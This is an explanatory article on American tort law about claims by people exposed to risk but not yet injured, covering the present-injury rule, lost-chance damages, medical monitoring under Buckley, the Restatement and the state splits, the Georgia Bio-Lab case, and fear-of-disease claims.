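# Tort liability for imposing risk on others without causing physical harm

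## What must a tort claim normally prove, and why is risk alone a problem?

A tort is a wrong for which the victim, rather than the state, can take the wrongdoer to court. Tort law is a branch of civil law, alongside contract and property, and covers wrongs such as car crashes, medical errors, defective products, defamation and trespass. A claimant who wins usually receives damages, which are money to compensate for a loss. Sometimes the court instead grants an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

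Most tort claims begin with somebody getting hurt. A smaller and more disputed group consists of *risk-only claims*, brought by people exposed to a danger that has not yet caused them physical injury or illness. Examples include a worker who breathed asbestos fibres for years but has no symptoms, a family whose well contains an industrial solvent, and the owner of a car from a batch with faulty brakes. Courts start from the position that such claims fail, because of what a tort claimant must prove.

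### The elements of negligence

Accidents mostly fall under the tort of negligence. Courts in most American states divide it into four elements, which Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, describe as an unchallenged orthodoxy:

- duty: the defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take reasonable care
- breach: the defendant failed to take that care
- harm: the claimant suffered actual damage
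- causation: the breach brought the harm about

Causation has two parts. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and it must not be so remote from the breach that it would be unreasonable to hold the defendant responsible.

In an ordinary negligence claim, risk bears on whether the defendant breached a duty. The duty is to keep risk at a reasonable level, since a duty to create no risk at all would make driving, building and surgery impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* gives the economists' version of the test. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when *B* < *pL*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss if the accident happens. A shopkeeper who could fit a handrail for $200 but instead runs a 1% chance of a fall causing a $50,000 loss is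 careless, because *pL* is $500. The probability of harm thus helps to settle whether the defendant behaved badly, but it does not give anybody a right to sue.

The claimant must prove each element on the *more-likely-than-not standard*, the civil standard of proof, which requires a probability above 50%. Recovery is traditionally all or nothing. A claimant who shows a 51% probability that the defendant's carelessness caused a $1 million injury recovers the full amount, while one who shows 49% recovers nothing.

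### The driver who misses

Suppose a driver goes through a town at twice the speed limit and misses a pedestrian by a few inches. Drivers owe pedestrians a duty of care, and a speed camera proves the breach. But the pedestrian is unhurt, so she cannot prove harm or causation. She therefore has no negligence claim, however close the car came and however likely it was to hit her. If she had broken her wrist jumping clear, she could have claimed for that injury.

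American judges have used almost this example. In *Janmark, Inc. v. Reidy*, a dispute between rival makers of miniature shopping carts, Easterbrook (1997) had to decide in which state a tort had occurred. He chose the state where the injury occurred, and remarked that speeding is wrongful but not tortious if no one is injured. In *Fogel v. Zell*, Posner (2000), a judge on the same federal appeals court, asked whether a pedestrian has a claim against the driver of every car that might hit him, and answered no. He also gave the example of a carmaker that goes bankrupt after selling ten million cars that may share a defect, of which a thousand have crashed. He thought it made no sense to say that the company owed all ten million owners money for a tort. Neither case involved a careless driver, and the court decided *Fogel* on another ground, that the bankruptcy trustee had given inadequate notice,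 but both judges took it as settled that a tort requires an injury.

The *present-injury rule* requires a negligence claimant to have already suffered physical harm, but courts sometimes compensate other losses. Much of the law on risk-only claims consists of arguments about those exceptions. Adar and Perry note that harm is also a condition of liability for fault outside English-speaking countries, in the French and German civil codes.

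The rule makes liability depend heavily on luck. If two drivers are equally reckless but only one hits somebody, that driver may owe a fortune while the other owes nothing. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports the philosopher John Oberdiek's view that a person whom a drunk driver almost hits could truthfully tell the driver "your act wronged me". Philosophers disagree about whether she would be right, but present negligence law would give her no remedy either way.

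Courts defend the rule mainly on practical grounds. In *Berry v. City of Chicago*, residents who feared lead poisoning after the city disturbed their old water pipes sought money for blood tests. Chief Justice Burke (2020) held for Illinois's highest court that an increased risk of harm is not itself an injury. She wrote that requiring a present injury gives judges and juries a workable standard, keeps trivial claims out of crowded courts and limits unpredictable liability. Schwartz and Appel (2024) quote this passage with approval in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*. Time limits provide another argument for the rule. Peisch and Matloff point out in *The Uninjured Plaintiff* that the period for bringing a claim generally starts when the claimant suffers an injury or learns of it. If exposure alone completed the tort, that period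 could start before people knew anything was wrong, and cautious people would sue early to avoid losing their claims.

Schwartz, Appel, Peisch and Matloff are all defense lawyers, and they present the case in its strongest form. The arguments about numbers and predictability are serious. The argument about triviality is weaker because harm is a poor measure of seriousness. A mild sprain satisfies the harm element, but a one-in-three chance of a fatal cancer does not.

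### Torts that need no damage

Negligence is unusual among the older torts in requiring loss. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a non-binding statement of American common law that courts often follow, distinguishes "injury" from "harm." As Peisch and Matloff explain, it defines injury as the invasion of any legally protected interest and harm as loss or detriment in fact. If a stranger crosses a landowner's field without leaving a mark, the landowner has suffered an injury but no harm. A man whose friend dies of natural causes has suffered harm but no injury.

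Several torts are complete on injury alone:

- trespass to land, which is entering another person's land without permission, even if the visit improves it
- battery, which is deliberate harmful or offensive contact, such as an unwanted kiss
- assault, which is deliberately making somebody expect such contact at any moment
- false imprisonment, which is deliberately confining somebody without lawful authority

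When the claimant proves one of these torts but has lost nothing, the court awards *nominal damages*, a token sum, often a single dollar, that recognizes that a right was violated. The victim of a broken contract can also receive nominal damages without any loss, because the breach itself is the wrong. Posner (1993) contrasted this with tort in *Stromberger v. 3M Company*, a fraud case, writing that there is no tort without injury, in the everyday sense of being left worse off. His statement is accurate for negligence but overlooks the torts just listed.

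If the driver steers at the pedestrian to frighten her and she sees the car coming, he commits assault even though he misses. If her back is turned and she learns of it only afterwards, there is no assault, because she never expected to be hit, even though her risk of death was the same. A claimant can therefore sometimes sue over a miss, but her claim is for the deliberate threat, regardless of how likely a collision was. Most people who bring risk-only claims were put at risk by carelessness rather than malice, so they must sue in negligence, which requires proof of harm.

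The difference has a historical explanation. Trespass began as a partly criminal action that English kings used to punish breaches of the peace, so nobody needed to show a loss. The criminal side disappeared at the end of the seventeenth century. Courts still allowed the civil action without proof of damage but, on Peisch and Matloff's account, were reluctant to extend it. Negligence emerged as a separate tort in the nineteenth century and from the beginning concerned carelessness that had injured someone.

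Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if they took every reasonable care. It traditionally applies to companies that blast rock, for example. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove harm.

### Risk that causes a loss and risk that is a loss

A lawyer whose client was exposed to a risk but not hurt has to show a harm that a court will accept. Adar and Perry divide the possible arguments into two kinds. One is that the risk has *caused* some other loss that has already happened, typically worry or expense. The other is that the risk *is* the loss, so that a person with a raised chance of cancer is already worse off, whatever she feels or spends.

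Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter, had no signs of illness after his employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He sued for two consequences of the exposure, his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups, and in 1997 the United States Supreme Court ruled against him on both. Worry and expense are real, but the law restricts compensation for each. Some courts compensate worry only if the claimant also suffered a physical injury, and more courts ask whether the claimant was at least in physical danger. Claims for expense face the *economic loss rule*, under which negligence law generally does not compensate financial loss unconnected to injury or property damage.

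The argument that risk is itself the loss has succeeded mainly in medical cases. If a doctor's mistake lowers a patient's chance of recovery, many courts treat the lost chance as harm and award

damages = fall in the chance of recovery × damages for the full injury.

If a missed diagnosis cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, and a court would award $1 million for the death, damages under this formula are $150,000. The doctrine is a narrow exception, which judges devised for patients who had already been harmed but could not prove that the doctor was a more likely cause than the original illness. A general version would compensate anyone whose risk had increased, multiplying the increase in probability by the size of the foreseeable harm, but Adar and Perry report that courts have not embraced it. They also see a logical difficulty in it. Creating an unreasonable risk proves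 breach, so if the same risk also proved harm, the harm element would no longer exclude any claims.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, reject the idea for a different reason. They argue that negligence law imposes duties not to cause injuries, so someone who has created a risk without causing an injury has not yet breached a duty. Adar and Perry think the duty concerns unreasonable risk from the start, and they would openly abolish the harm requirement instead of stretching the meaning of "harm". Courts have not fully adopted either proposal and decide risk-only claims one type of loss at a time.

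Whether risk is itself a loss or must cause one affects who is paid and how much. Suppose an exposure adds a 1% chance of an illness for which a court would award $1 million. If the risk itself is the loss, every exposed person is owed $10,000, even those who never learn of the exposure. If the risk must cause a loss, a person who pays $400 for a scan can claim at most $400 for the scan, and a person who neither worries nor spends anything has no claim.

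| Risk-only claim | What it pays for | Relation of risk to loss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical monitoring | Periodic tests to find a disease early | Causes expense |
| Fear of disease | Distress at the prospect of illness | Causes worry |
| Raised chance of future harm | A share of the damages for the harm itself | Is the loss |
| Product defect or data leak with no consequences yet | Repair, protection or lost value | Usually causes expense or lost value |
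| Precautions against a danger | The cost of removing or guarding against it | Causes expense |
| Injunction | Nothing: the court orders the defendant to act or stop | No past loss needed if harm is close to certain |

Goldberg and Zipursky dispute some of these labels and would not class two of the claims as ordinary negligence. They regard a valid fear claim as related to assault, and medical monitoring as a court order to fund care before any tort is complete.

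### Why latent disease put the rule under pressure

A pedestrian put at risk by a speeding car loses little under the present-injury rule, because within a second or two she is either hit and has a claim or is safe and does not need one. The rule works much less well for a *latent disease*, an illness that appears years after the exposure that caused it. Starting in the 1970s and 1980s, American courts had to deal with large numbers of people who had breathed, swallowed or worked with something dangerous and did not know whether it would make them ill.

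Part of the difficulty was that many people who inhaled asbestos at work in the 1940s developed serious diseases long afterwards, some much later than others, and by then manufacturers had gone bankrupt. Posner described in *Fogel* how arbitrary it seemed to spend everything a bankrupt company had left on the people who happened to fall ill before the court's deadline. Courts responded by appointing representatives for future victims, and Congress eventually ratified the settlements those representatives had negotiated.

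A claimant who must wait for harm may find nobody left to pay. *Fogel* concerned concrete water pipe, and Posner compared laying defective pipe to inhaling a dangerous substance. Interpace sold the pipe to about 10,000 buyers in the 1970s. The firm that took over Interpace went bankrupt in 1991, and the deadline for claims passed in April 1993. Denver's pipes burst in May 1997. When the city then claimed more than $17 million, the manufacturer no longer existed and its successor was an empty shell.

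The number of people exposed, however, was a reason not to compensate for risk alone. Only nine of the 10,000 pipe buyers had suffered damage by the time of the decision. If a court had compensated all of them for the risk in the 1970s, nearly all the money would have gone to buyers who, as far as anyone could tell in 2000, had lost nothing. Toxic exposures raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a contaminated water supply can reach a whole town and nobody can say which small fraction of residents will become ill.

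Causation is also hard to prove when an illness has several possible causes. A broken leg after a crash was probably caused by the crash, but lung cancer may come from asbestos, smoking or neither. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 would have developed a certain cancer anyway, and a factory's emissions add 50 more cases. If these figures are the only evidence, the probability that the factory caused any one patient's cancer is 50 in 150, or one third. No patient can meet the more-likely-than-not standard, so the factory pays nothing for the 50 cancers it caused. If it had added 101 cases, the probability would have been just over one half for each of the 201 patients, and the factory would have owed full damages to all of them, including the 100 whose cancer it did not cause.

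Exposed people were usually advised to wait and sue if they became ill, but by then the defendant might be gone, and the claimant might be unable to prove the cause. For some diseases waiting was also medically dangerous, since a tumour that doctors find early is often easier to treat. American courts made one of their first concessions here, by allowing uninjured people to recover the cost of medical monitoring. No court had allowed this until the 1980s, according to Schwartz and Appel, who cite a 1984 federal appeals decision, *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed*.

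## When must a defendant pay for medical monitoring of people who are not ill?

People bring claims for *medical monitoring* after being exposed to a hazard but before any symptoms appear. They want the defendant to pay for periodic scans, blood tests and appointments, usually for many years, so that doctors can find a disease early and treat it. Courts treat this cost as separate from compensation for fear or for the raised risk itself. About a third of American states allow such claims in some form.

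### The first cases and *Buckley*

The earliest successful claim followed the 1975 crash near Saigon of a Lockheed military transport carrying orphans out of Vietnam. The survivors' representatives alleged that the accident had harmed the children's brains in ways that only specialist examinations would reveal. In *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984), a federal appeals court upheld an order making Lockheed pay into a fund for those examinations. The judges imagined a motorcyclist who runs a red light and knocks down a man, who lands on his head. Doctors advise a series of tests, which find no injury. The judges thought the motorcyclist should plainly pay for the tests anyway.

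According to FindLaw's *Medical Monitoring Rights and The Questions of Occupational and Environmental Exposure*, the court based the award on the children's interest in avoiding examinations that the defendant's negligence had made necessary, not on a raised risk of disease, which it considered too speculative. On this reasoning, the claimant has already suffered a loss because they need the tests now. Ten business groups that oppose monitoring dispute the precedent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), arguing that the children already had a neurological disorder and therefore a present injury. But the examinations were supposed to find out which children had the disorder, so the groups are assuming the results.

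New Jersey's highest court applied the idea to pollution three years later. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), chemicals from a municipal landfill had contaminated residents' wells, and the court let the residents recover the cost of regular check-ups even though they were not ill. The high courts of Utah and California also allowed recovery of monitoring costs in 1993, and Pennsylvania's did in 1997.

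The United States Supreme Court, by contrast, rejected a claim for monitoring costs in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, the railway pipe fitter, had spent about an hour of each working day removing insulation from pipes, often covering himself in asbestos dust. He sued under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which gives injured railway workers a claim against their employer in place of workers' compensation. His monitoring claim was for $34,200, the cost of extra check-ups at $950 a year for 36 years.

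The justices rejected the monitoring claim by seven votes to two, for reasons that Schwartz and Appel summarize. Tens of millions of people exposed to harmful substances might qualify for some kind of monitoring, and even modest annual costs add up over a lifetime. Doctors disagree about which tests are useful, and judges would struggle to separate tests needed because of the exposure from the check-ups everybody should have. Many workers also have health plans that would pay for monitoring anyway.

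*Buckley* interpreted a federal statute, so state courts remained free to disagree. The justices considered only a full-scale right to a lump sum and expressed no view on narrower rules. Their policy arguments have still been influential. Most state high courts to consider the question since 1997 have rejected monitoring claims by people who are not ill, although West Virginia (1999), Missouri (2007), Massachusetts (2009), Maryland (2013) and Nevada (2014) allowed them in some form.

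### The Restatement's five requirements

The American Law Institute started work on a monitoring rule in 2019, for the last part of its third Restatement of Torts. The drafters, called Reporters, were the law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and Michael Green. Under the text that the Institute's members debated in May 2023, a defendant must pay for monitoring, even without present bodily harm, if five conditions hold:

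1. The defendant exposed the claimant to a significantly increased risk of serious future bodily harm.
2. The defendant committed a tort in doing so, which caused the need for monitoring, and the monitoring is within the scope of the defendant's liability.
3. A programme of tests exists that makes earlier detection and treatment both possible and beneficial.
4. The programme differs from what doctors would normally recommend without the exposure.
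5. By generally accepted medical standards, the programme is reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce the harm.

Most of the dispute is about the first condition. The Reporters set no figure for a "significant" increase, but they gave an illustration in which a chemical raises a person's risk of cancer from 0.8% to 2%. They regarded this as well above the level at which a jury should hear the claim. Among 1,000 people with that exposure, one would expect 20 cancers instead of 8, and the other 980 people would never have the disease. In a comment on the rule, the Reporters added that even a doubled or tripled risk is insignificant if the probability remains minuscule. If a risk doubled from one in a million to two in a million, the expected number of extra cases in a town of 10,000 people would be 0.01, and testing everyone would be pointless.

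The illustration is consistent with the comment, because the comment concerns minuscule probabilities and a 2% chance of cancer is not minuscule. Schwartz and Appel think the illustration undercuts the comment, since an increase of 1.2 percentage points is itself small. A better criticism is that the two examples are so far apart that they give little help to a judge faced with an increase from 0.01% to 0.1%.

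The illustration also bears on proof of causation. If an exposure adds 12 cancers to the 8 that would have occurred anyway, the probability that it caused any one of the 20 is 60%, so each patient could later meet the more-likely-than-not standard. If it had instead added 8 cancers to 12, the probability would be 40%, no patient could meet the standard, and the defendant might only ever pay for monitoring.

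The harm must also be serious, which the Reporters defined as liable to cause significant impairment or death. Male pattern baldness would not qualify, even if a chemical greatly increased the chance of it.

Under the second condition, the claimant need not show that she is already hurt, but she must still prove every other element of a tort. A factory that took reasonable care therefore owes nothing for monitoring, unless its activity is subject to strict liability.

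The remaining three conditions are medical. The third rules out payment for a test that detects a disease early if doctors can do nothing useful about it. Under the fourth, a 55-year-old cannot charge a polluter for an annual scan that doctors already advise everyone over 50 to have. The fifth excludes tests whose dangers or false alarms outweigh their benefits. Schwartz and Appel consider these limits rather obvious, since no court should order worthless testing, but they concede that courts have not always spelled them out.

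The Restatement rule is broader than existing law in one respect, because it covers any tortious conduct that significantly raises the risk of serious harm, even if no toxic substance is involved. The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals, by contrast, requires significant exposure to "a proven hazardous substance", and courts in Pennsylvania and Florida use the same phrase. In 2005, a Pennsylvania court rejected claims by patients who alleged that a hospital had carelessly reviewed their Pap smears, a screening test for cervical cancer, because nobody had exposed them to a hazardous substance. Under the Restatement rule, their claims would have depended on whether the hospital's mistakes significantly increased their risk and made additional tests necessary. James Beck, a defense lawyer and Institute member, found only one state, Nevada, that already allows uninjured people to claim without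 toxic exposure. The *Friends* case, however, concerned a plane crash rather than toxic exposure.

Earlier drafts contained tighter limits. The 2020 version denied recovery if the defendant's liability would be "indeterminate", and a later draft excluded costs that insurance or a government fund would cover. The Reporters called these provisions "quite novel" and moved them into a comment as options. Under that comment, a court could also excuse a defendant if paying for monitoring would endanger compensation for people who later became ill. Schwartz and Appel object that no court had adopted such a defence and that the comment gives no guidance on how to prove it.

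Members of the American Law Institute ran out of time to vote on the rule in 2023, but they rejected four amendments. The Institute's *Special Instructions* for the next meeting lists them: one to require a present physical injury, one to replace the rule with a neutral state-by-state description, one to limit recovery to people who had paid or would pay for monitoring, and one to bar monitoring that posed a significant risk to recovery by people already injured. On 20 May 2024, another attempt to replace the rule failed and members approved the draft (American Law Institute, *Actions Taken at the Annual Meeting*, 2024).

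The 2024 draft added the word "particular" to the 2023 text, so that it now refers to an increased risk of "a particular serious future bodily harm". This suggests that a claimant must name the disease she wants doctors to look for, and cannot rely on a general rise in her risk of illness. The Reporters also added comments in which they play down the fear of a flood of lawsuits and object to calling these claims "no-injury". Schwartz and Appel judged that the early 2024 revisions tightened the language without changing the substance. The members approved the whole volume on 19 May 2025, according to the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2025), and the approved drafts represent the Institute's position until it publishes the official text.

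### How the states divide

State law falls into roughly five groups.

| Approach | Examples | What a claimant without symptoms needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cause of action | West Virginia, *Bower* (1999) | Tortious exposure to a proven hazardous substance that raises the risk of a serious latent disease |
| Remedy for another tort | Maryland, *Albright* (2013); Nevada, *Sadler* (2014) | An established tort, with monitoring as one item of damages |
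| Subcellular change | Massachusetts, *Donovan* (2009) | A physical change in the body, even one without symptoms |
| Statute | Vermont | Tortious release of a toxic substance from a large facility |
| Rejection | Michigan, *Henry* (2005); New York, *Caronia* (2013); Illinois, *Berry* (2020); New Hampshire, *Brown* (2023); Delaware, *Baker* (2023) | A present physical injury |

Whether a court treats medical monitoring as a cause of action or as a remedy can affect what the judge tells the jury and whether thousands of people can sue together. Schwartz and Appel count only five states that have created an independent cause of action. Nevada's Supreme Court refused to create one in 2001, then accepted monitoring costs as an item of damages in 2014. The Restatement lets each court choose either form.

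In *Donovan v. Philip Morris*, a case brought by smokers, a Massachusetts court compromised by requiring a physical change but accepting one that no patient would notice. According to Bloomberg Law's *A Growing Number of States Recognize Medical Monitoring Claims*, the defendant's negligence must have exposed the claimant to a hazardous substance that produced "at least, subcellular changes", and those changes must have substantially increased the risk of serious disease. An effective test must also exist, and early treatment must significantly reduce the danger. How many people the physical requirement excludes depends on how small a change a laboratory can detect.

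Federal judges have reached the opposite conclusion on similar evidence. Beck, writing as Bexis (2023) on a blog about drug and device litigation, cites a 2009 decision involving Union Carbide under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal statute on nuclear accidents. The appeals court held that DNA damage and cell death created only a possibility of disease and were not bodily injury.

Courts that reject claims for medical monitoring give overlapping reasons. In *Henry v. Dow Chemical*, Michigan's Supreme Court refused to set up a screening programme for people exposed to dioxin, partly because their claims could use up money needed by those already ill. New York's highest court, ruling against smokers in *Caronia v. Philip Morris*, wrote that requiring physical harm identifies the people who really have a claim and keeps out unfounded claims. In *Baker v. Croda*, which concerned ethylene oxide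 from a chemical plant, Delaware's Supreme Court found the policy arguments in *Buckley* as strong as they had been 26 years earlier. Kentucky's Supreme Court, in a case about the diet drug combination Fen-Phen, preferred to let the legislature decide whether to allow such claims.

*Brown v. Saint-Gobain*, a New Hampshire case, tested the distinction between injury and harm most directly. People exposed to PFOA, an industrial chemical, argued in their *Plaintiffs' Brief* (2022) that courts that oppose monitoring claims had overlooked the Restatement's definition of injury, which a person can meet before her health declines. Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023) reports that the court rejected this argument and held that neither an increased risk of illness nor the present cost of testing is itself an injury in negligence law.

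State legislatures have both restricted and created monitoring claims. Louisiana's Supreme Court recognized these claims in 1998, but the legislature soon overrode that decision by requiring a manifest injury. Vermont's legislature created a monitoring claim for people without any present injury or disease.

Counts of the states that allow monitoring without present physical injury differ. The appendix to the Restatement draft lists 16 states and the District of Columbia that allow it or appear to, and 19 states that reject it or appear to. The law in the other 15 states is unclear, divided or missing. Beck and another defense lawyer, John Beisner, counted 28 states against and 14 jurisdictions in favour.

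Part of the disagreement concerns Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York. The Reporters count all three among the states that allow recovery for monitoring, but note that claimants there must show some change at the cellular or subclinical level. Beisner and Beck count them among the states that reject "no-injury" claims, because they consider the required bodily change an injury. New York's position is doubtful in any case, because some lower courts still awarded monitoring costs after *Caronia* to people who had proved another tort, and a federal appeals court has questioned whether they should.

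Much of the remaining gap probably comes from states whose highest court has never ruled. The 28 include Arkansas, Iowa, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Washington, but for those states the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites federal trial court decisions, in which a judge had to predict what the state's own courts would do. The critics' total is therefore a poor measure of how many states have settled the question, though it is a fair measure of where claimants are likely to lose. The Reporters originally claimed that a "slim majority" of courts favoured monitoring, but later wrote that the courts that had squarely considered it were about evenly divided, with no clear trend either way. Bexis (2023) complained that they kept this wording even after Illinois and New Hampshire had rejected monitoring. His complaint is reasonable, since Delaware's high court also rejected it later that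 year.

Colorado's intermediate appeals court addressed the issue in *Smith v. Terumo BCT*, decided on 30 October 2025. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Appellees* (2025), Edward Smith had sued Terumo and its sterilization business on behalf of himself and others in the same position. The Chamber now cites the decision in support of the present-injury rule.

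### What Georgia's Supreme Court left open

Georgia is also on Beisner and Beck's list of 28. In 2026 its Supreme Court had the chance to confirm their reading and declined.

The case began with a fire on 29 September 2024 at a factory in Conyers where Bio-Lab made swimming pool chemicals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, in *In re Bio-Lab Class Actions* (2025), described a toxic plume visible up to 30 miles away, an evacuation alert for more than 17,000 residents and an order for more than 90,000 people to stay indoors. Residents and businesses sued in negligence, trespass, nuisance and strict liability. They sought to represent everyone who lived, worked, owned property or ran a business within 25 miles, and to make the defendants pay for a monitoring fund. Some of the named residents described coughing, headaches and other symptoms, but the proposed class excluded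 personal injury claims.

The federal judge could not tell whether Georgia law allowed such a fund without a present physical injury, so she asked the state's highest court, and also asked what standard claimants would have to meet. Justice Bethel (2026), writing for a court without dissent in *Bio-Lab, Inc. et al. v. Fannie Tartt et al* on 18 August, answered that claimants who want an injunction must first have an injury that Georgia law recognizes, and must then meet the usual conditions for an injunction. Money damages must be inadequate, and if the injury is only threatened, it must be imminent, since mere apprehension is not enough.

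The court went no further. It did not decide:

- whether exposure to a toxic substance without physical injury is an injury that Georgia law recognizes
- whether these residents had alleged any recognized injury
- whether Georgia's courts have the power to order a monitoring fund
- whether monitoring is a cause of action or a remedy

The first two points went back to the federal judge. Bethel thought that federal law probably governed the form of any injunction in a case like this, so the state court did not need to rule on the fund. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, reads the decision as preserving defendants' ability to challenge monitoring as a remedy. That is correct, but the decision equally preserves the residents' ability to ask for monitoring.

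Parts of the opinion support each side. Bethel did not say the injury must be physical. His examples of recognized injuries include the invasion of property rights, for which a claimant need not prove any loss. The residents allege that smoke and debris settled on their land, so they might use trespass to satisfy the first condition, although they would still have to explain why a trespass to land calls for medical tests. Bethel also cited a 2019 Georgia case that allowed a claim over an "imminent and substantial" risk of identity theft. The Chamber argues that a disease that may appear years later is not imminent in that sense. The residents could reply that they need the tests now, as the children did in *Friends*, but the Georgia court has not said whether that would be enough.

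### Does monitoring increase what defendants owe?

Courts' most common objection is that liability would have no limit. Schwartz and Appel point out that about 73 million Americans live within three miles of a Superfund site, a polluted place on a federal clean-up list. But to claim under the Restatement rule, these people would still have to show a tort, a significantly increased risk and a useful test.

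West Virginia provides more direct evidence. When its high court created the claim in 1999, a dissenting judge warned that almost every resident of the state could now sue. Thousands did, often in class actions. One court upheld an award of $130 million for about 8,500 people, or roughly $15,000 each, and in another case about 50,000 people became eligible for blood tests. But a jury rejected a monitoring claim by smokers, and the claims became less attractive to lawyers after the high court ruled in 2010 that punitive damages were not available. Liability has been heavy for particular polluters, but well short of what the dissenting judge predicted. Geistfeld (2024), in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*, concludes that the states which allow monitoring have not been overwhelmed by claims.

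A second objection is that payments to healthy people leave less for the sick. In *Buckley* the Court compared the $34,200 claim with asbestos settlements between 1988 and 1993, which averaged about $12,500 for injured claimants and $8,810 for those whose illness was not cancer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Buckley's figure was an opening demand, spread over 36 years, while the others were sums that claimants had accepted in settlement. But money for asbestos claimants was short. Asbestos claims have bankrupted more than 140 companies, and the trusts that took over their debts pay claimants between 1.1% and just under 60% of what their claims are worth.

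Geistfeld's reply starts from an old rule that injured people cannot recover for losses they could reasonably have avoided. In turn, the defendant pays for reasonable steps to limit the damage, and monitoring is such a step. It is reasonable only if it reduces the expected cost of future illness by more than the tests cost, so reasonable monitoring lowers the defendant's total bill.

Some invented figures show how this works. Take the 1,000 people in the Restatement's illustration, with 12 extra cancers among them. Suppose the defendant would owe $1 million for each cancer found late and $400,000 for each found early. Finding all 12 early would save the defendant $7.2 million, or $7,200 per exposed person. A programme costing $3,000 per person over its whole life would more than pay for itself. A programme on the scale that Buckley requested would cost $34.2 million, so Geistfeld's argument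 would not support it.

However, the reply assumes that the defendant would otherwise have paid for the cancers. If victims cannot prove what made them ill, or nobody sues, early detection saves the defendant nothing and the tests only add to its costs. The savings then go to patients and their insurers. That may be a good reason to order monitoring, but it is not the reason Geistfeld gives here.

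He has another argument for judges who think that physical harm deserves priority over financial loss. Courts have long preferred preventing irreparable injury to compensating for it afterwards, and cancer is such an injury. Making exposed people wait until they have cancer to sue gives them the inferior remedy. In his view, future victims deserve the same protection as present ones, so spending money to detect their disease does not unfairly divert it from present victims.

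Geistfeld therefore proposes two limits. Nobody should receive more for monitoring than a physically injured person could recover from the same bankrupt defendant, and courts should deduct whatever health insurance would pay. Under the first limit, Buckley might have received a sum closer to $12,500 than to $34,200, but he would still have received something. The second limit addresses the concern about double payment, but it gives the company that created the danger less reason to be careful in the future, because the insurer pays for the tests instead.

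Finally, Geistfeld considers the economic loss rule, since the cost of a test is a financial loss. In defective product cases, one justification for that rule is that buyers can protect their financial interests by contract. He answers that consumers cannot bargain sensibly over a hidden danger to their health. People who took Fen-Phen, for example, had no warning that the two drugs together could damage their heart valves.

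### Lump sums and supervised funds

These arguments depend considerably on how the defendant pays. Ordinary tort damages come as a single sum that the claimant can spend as she likes. Schwartz and Appel cite cases in which people who received money for monitoring did not spend it on tests. When that happens, the award does not help detect disease early, which is its main justification.

A supervised fund avoids this by paying only for the tests people take. If the court orders it, the defendant keeps any money that isn't used. Lockheed paid into a fund in the *Friends* case, and the Bio-Lab residents want one. The Restatement's Reporters had previously called a fund the preferred approach. Shortly before the 2023 debate, they made it the normal method except in "exceptional circumstances", which they did not specify.

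A court that orders a monitoring fund, however, must decide which diseases to look for, who is eligible, how often to test them, which doctors to use and when to stop, and it may have to revise these decisions as medical knowledge changes. Michigan's Supreme Court considered this a sufficient reason to refuse to order one. It thought that judges lacked the necessary expertise in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and that the clerical work would overwhelm them.

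Addressing one of the two practical objections therefore makes the other worse. A lump sum is easy to administer but also easy to misspend. Paying through a fund makes misuse unlikely but requires years of supervision. Supervision should be manageable for a small group facing one well-understood disease with a standard test. It would be much harder for everyone within 25 miles of a chemical fire, when the residents say they have not yet identified everything in the smoke.

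## When does American law compensate fear of a future disease?

Someone who has breathed asbestos or drunk contaminated water may spend decades afraid of a cancer that never comes. Lawyers treat this fear as a form of *emotional distress*, which also includes fright and grief. A claimant whose distress accompanies a physical injury can normally recover for both. If there is no physical injury and the defendant was merely careless, American courts deny recovery by default but make exceptions.

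### Three tests for distress without injury

Under the *physical impact test*, the defendant's carelessness must have brought something into physical contact with the claimant. The wider *zone-of-danger test*, as the U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), also covers people whom the defendant's conduct puts at immediate risk of physical harm. A pedestrian whom a speeding driver narrowly misses may therefore have a claim for her fright, but not for the danger itself. One precedent for the test, an 1898 case from South Carolina, concerned a train that barely missed the claimant.

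The third approach is based on *foreseeability*, meaning whether the defendant should have expected its carelessness to seriously distress someone in the claimant's position. California's Supreme Court moved toward this approach in 1980, when it stopped requiring a physical injury and instead required some guarantee from the circumstances that the distress was genuine.

These tests were mostly designed for accidents. A worker who has inhaled a carcinogen but is well fits them awkwardly:

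| Test | What the claimant must show | The healthy worker's position |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impact | Physical contact caused by carelessness | Depends on whether breathing in fibres counts as an impact |
| Zone of danger | An impact, or an immediate risk of physical harm | Usually loses, because any harm is years away |
| Foreseeability | Serious distress that the defendant should have foreseen | May win if the fear is reasonable, unless the court adds another limit |

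### Why asbestos dust was not an impact

The Supreme Court adopted the zone-of-danger test for railway workers in *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Gottshall* (1994), a case brought by a man who had watched a colleague die at work. Three years later Michael Buckley, who had feared cancer since attending an asbestos awareness class in 1987, tried to satisfy the "impact" half of the test. One of his experts estimated that his exposure to asbestos had added between 1% and 5% to his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease, and the other estimated 1% to 3%. A federal appeals court accepted that his contact with the dust was an impact because it was "massive, lengthy, and tangible".

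The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Breyer wrote that contact with a substance does not count as an impact if the only threat is a disease it might cause substantially later. The precedents behind *Gottshall* involved car crashes, gas explosions and train collisions, where any injury is immediate. Breyer found only three asbestos decisions that directly supported Buckley, none of them from a state's highest court.

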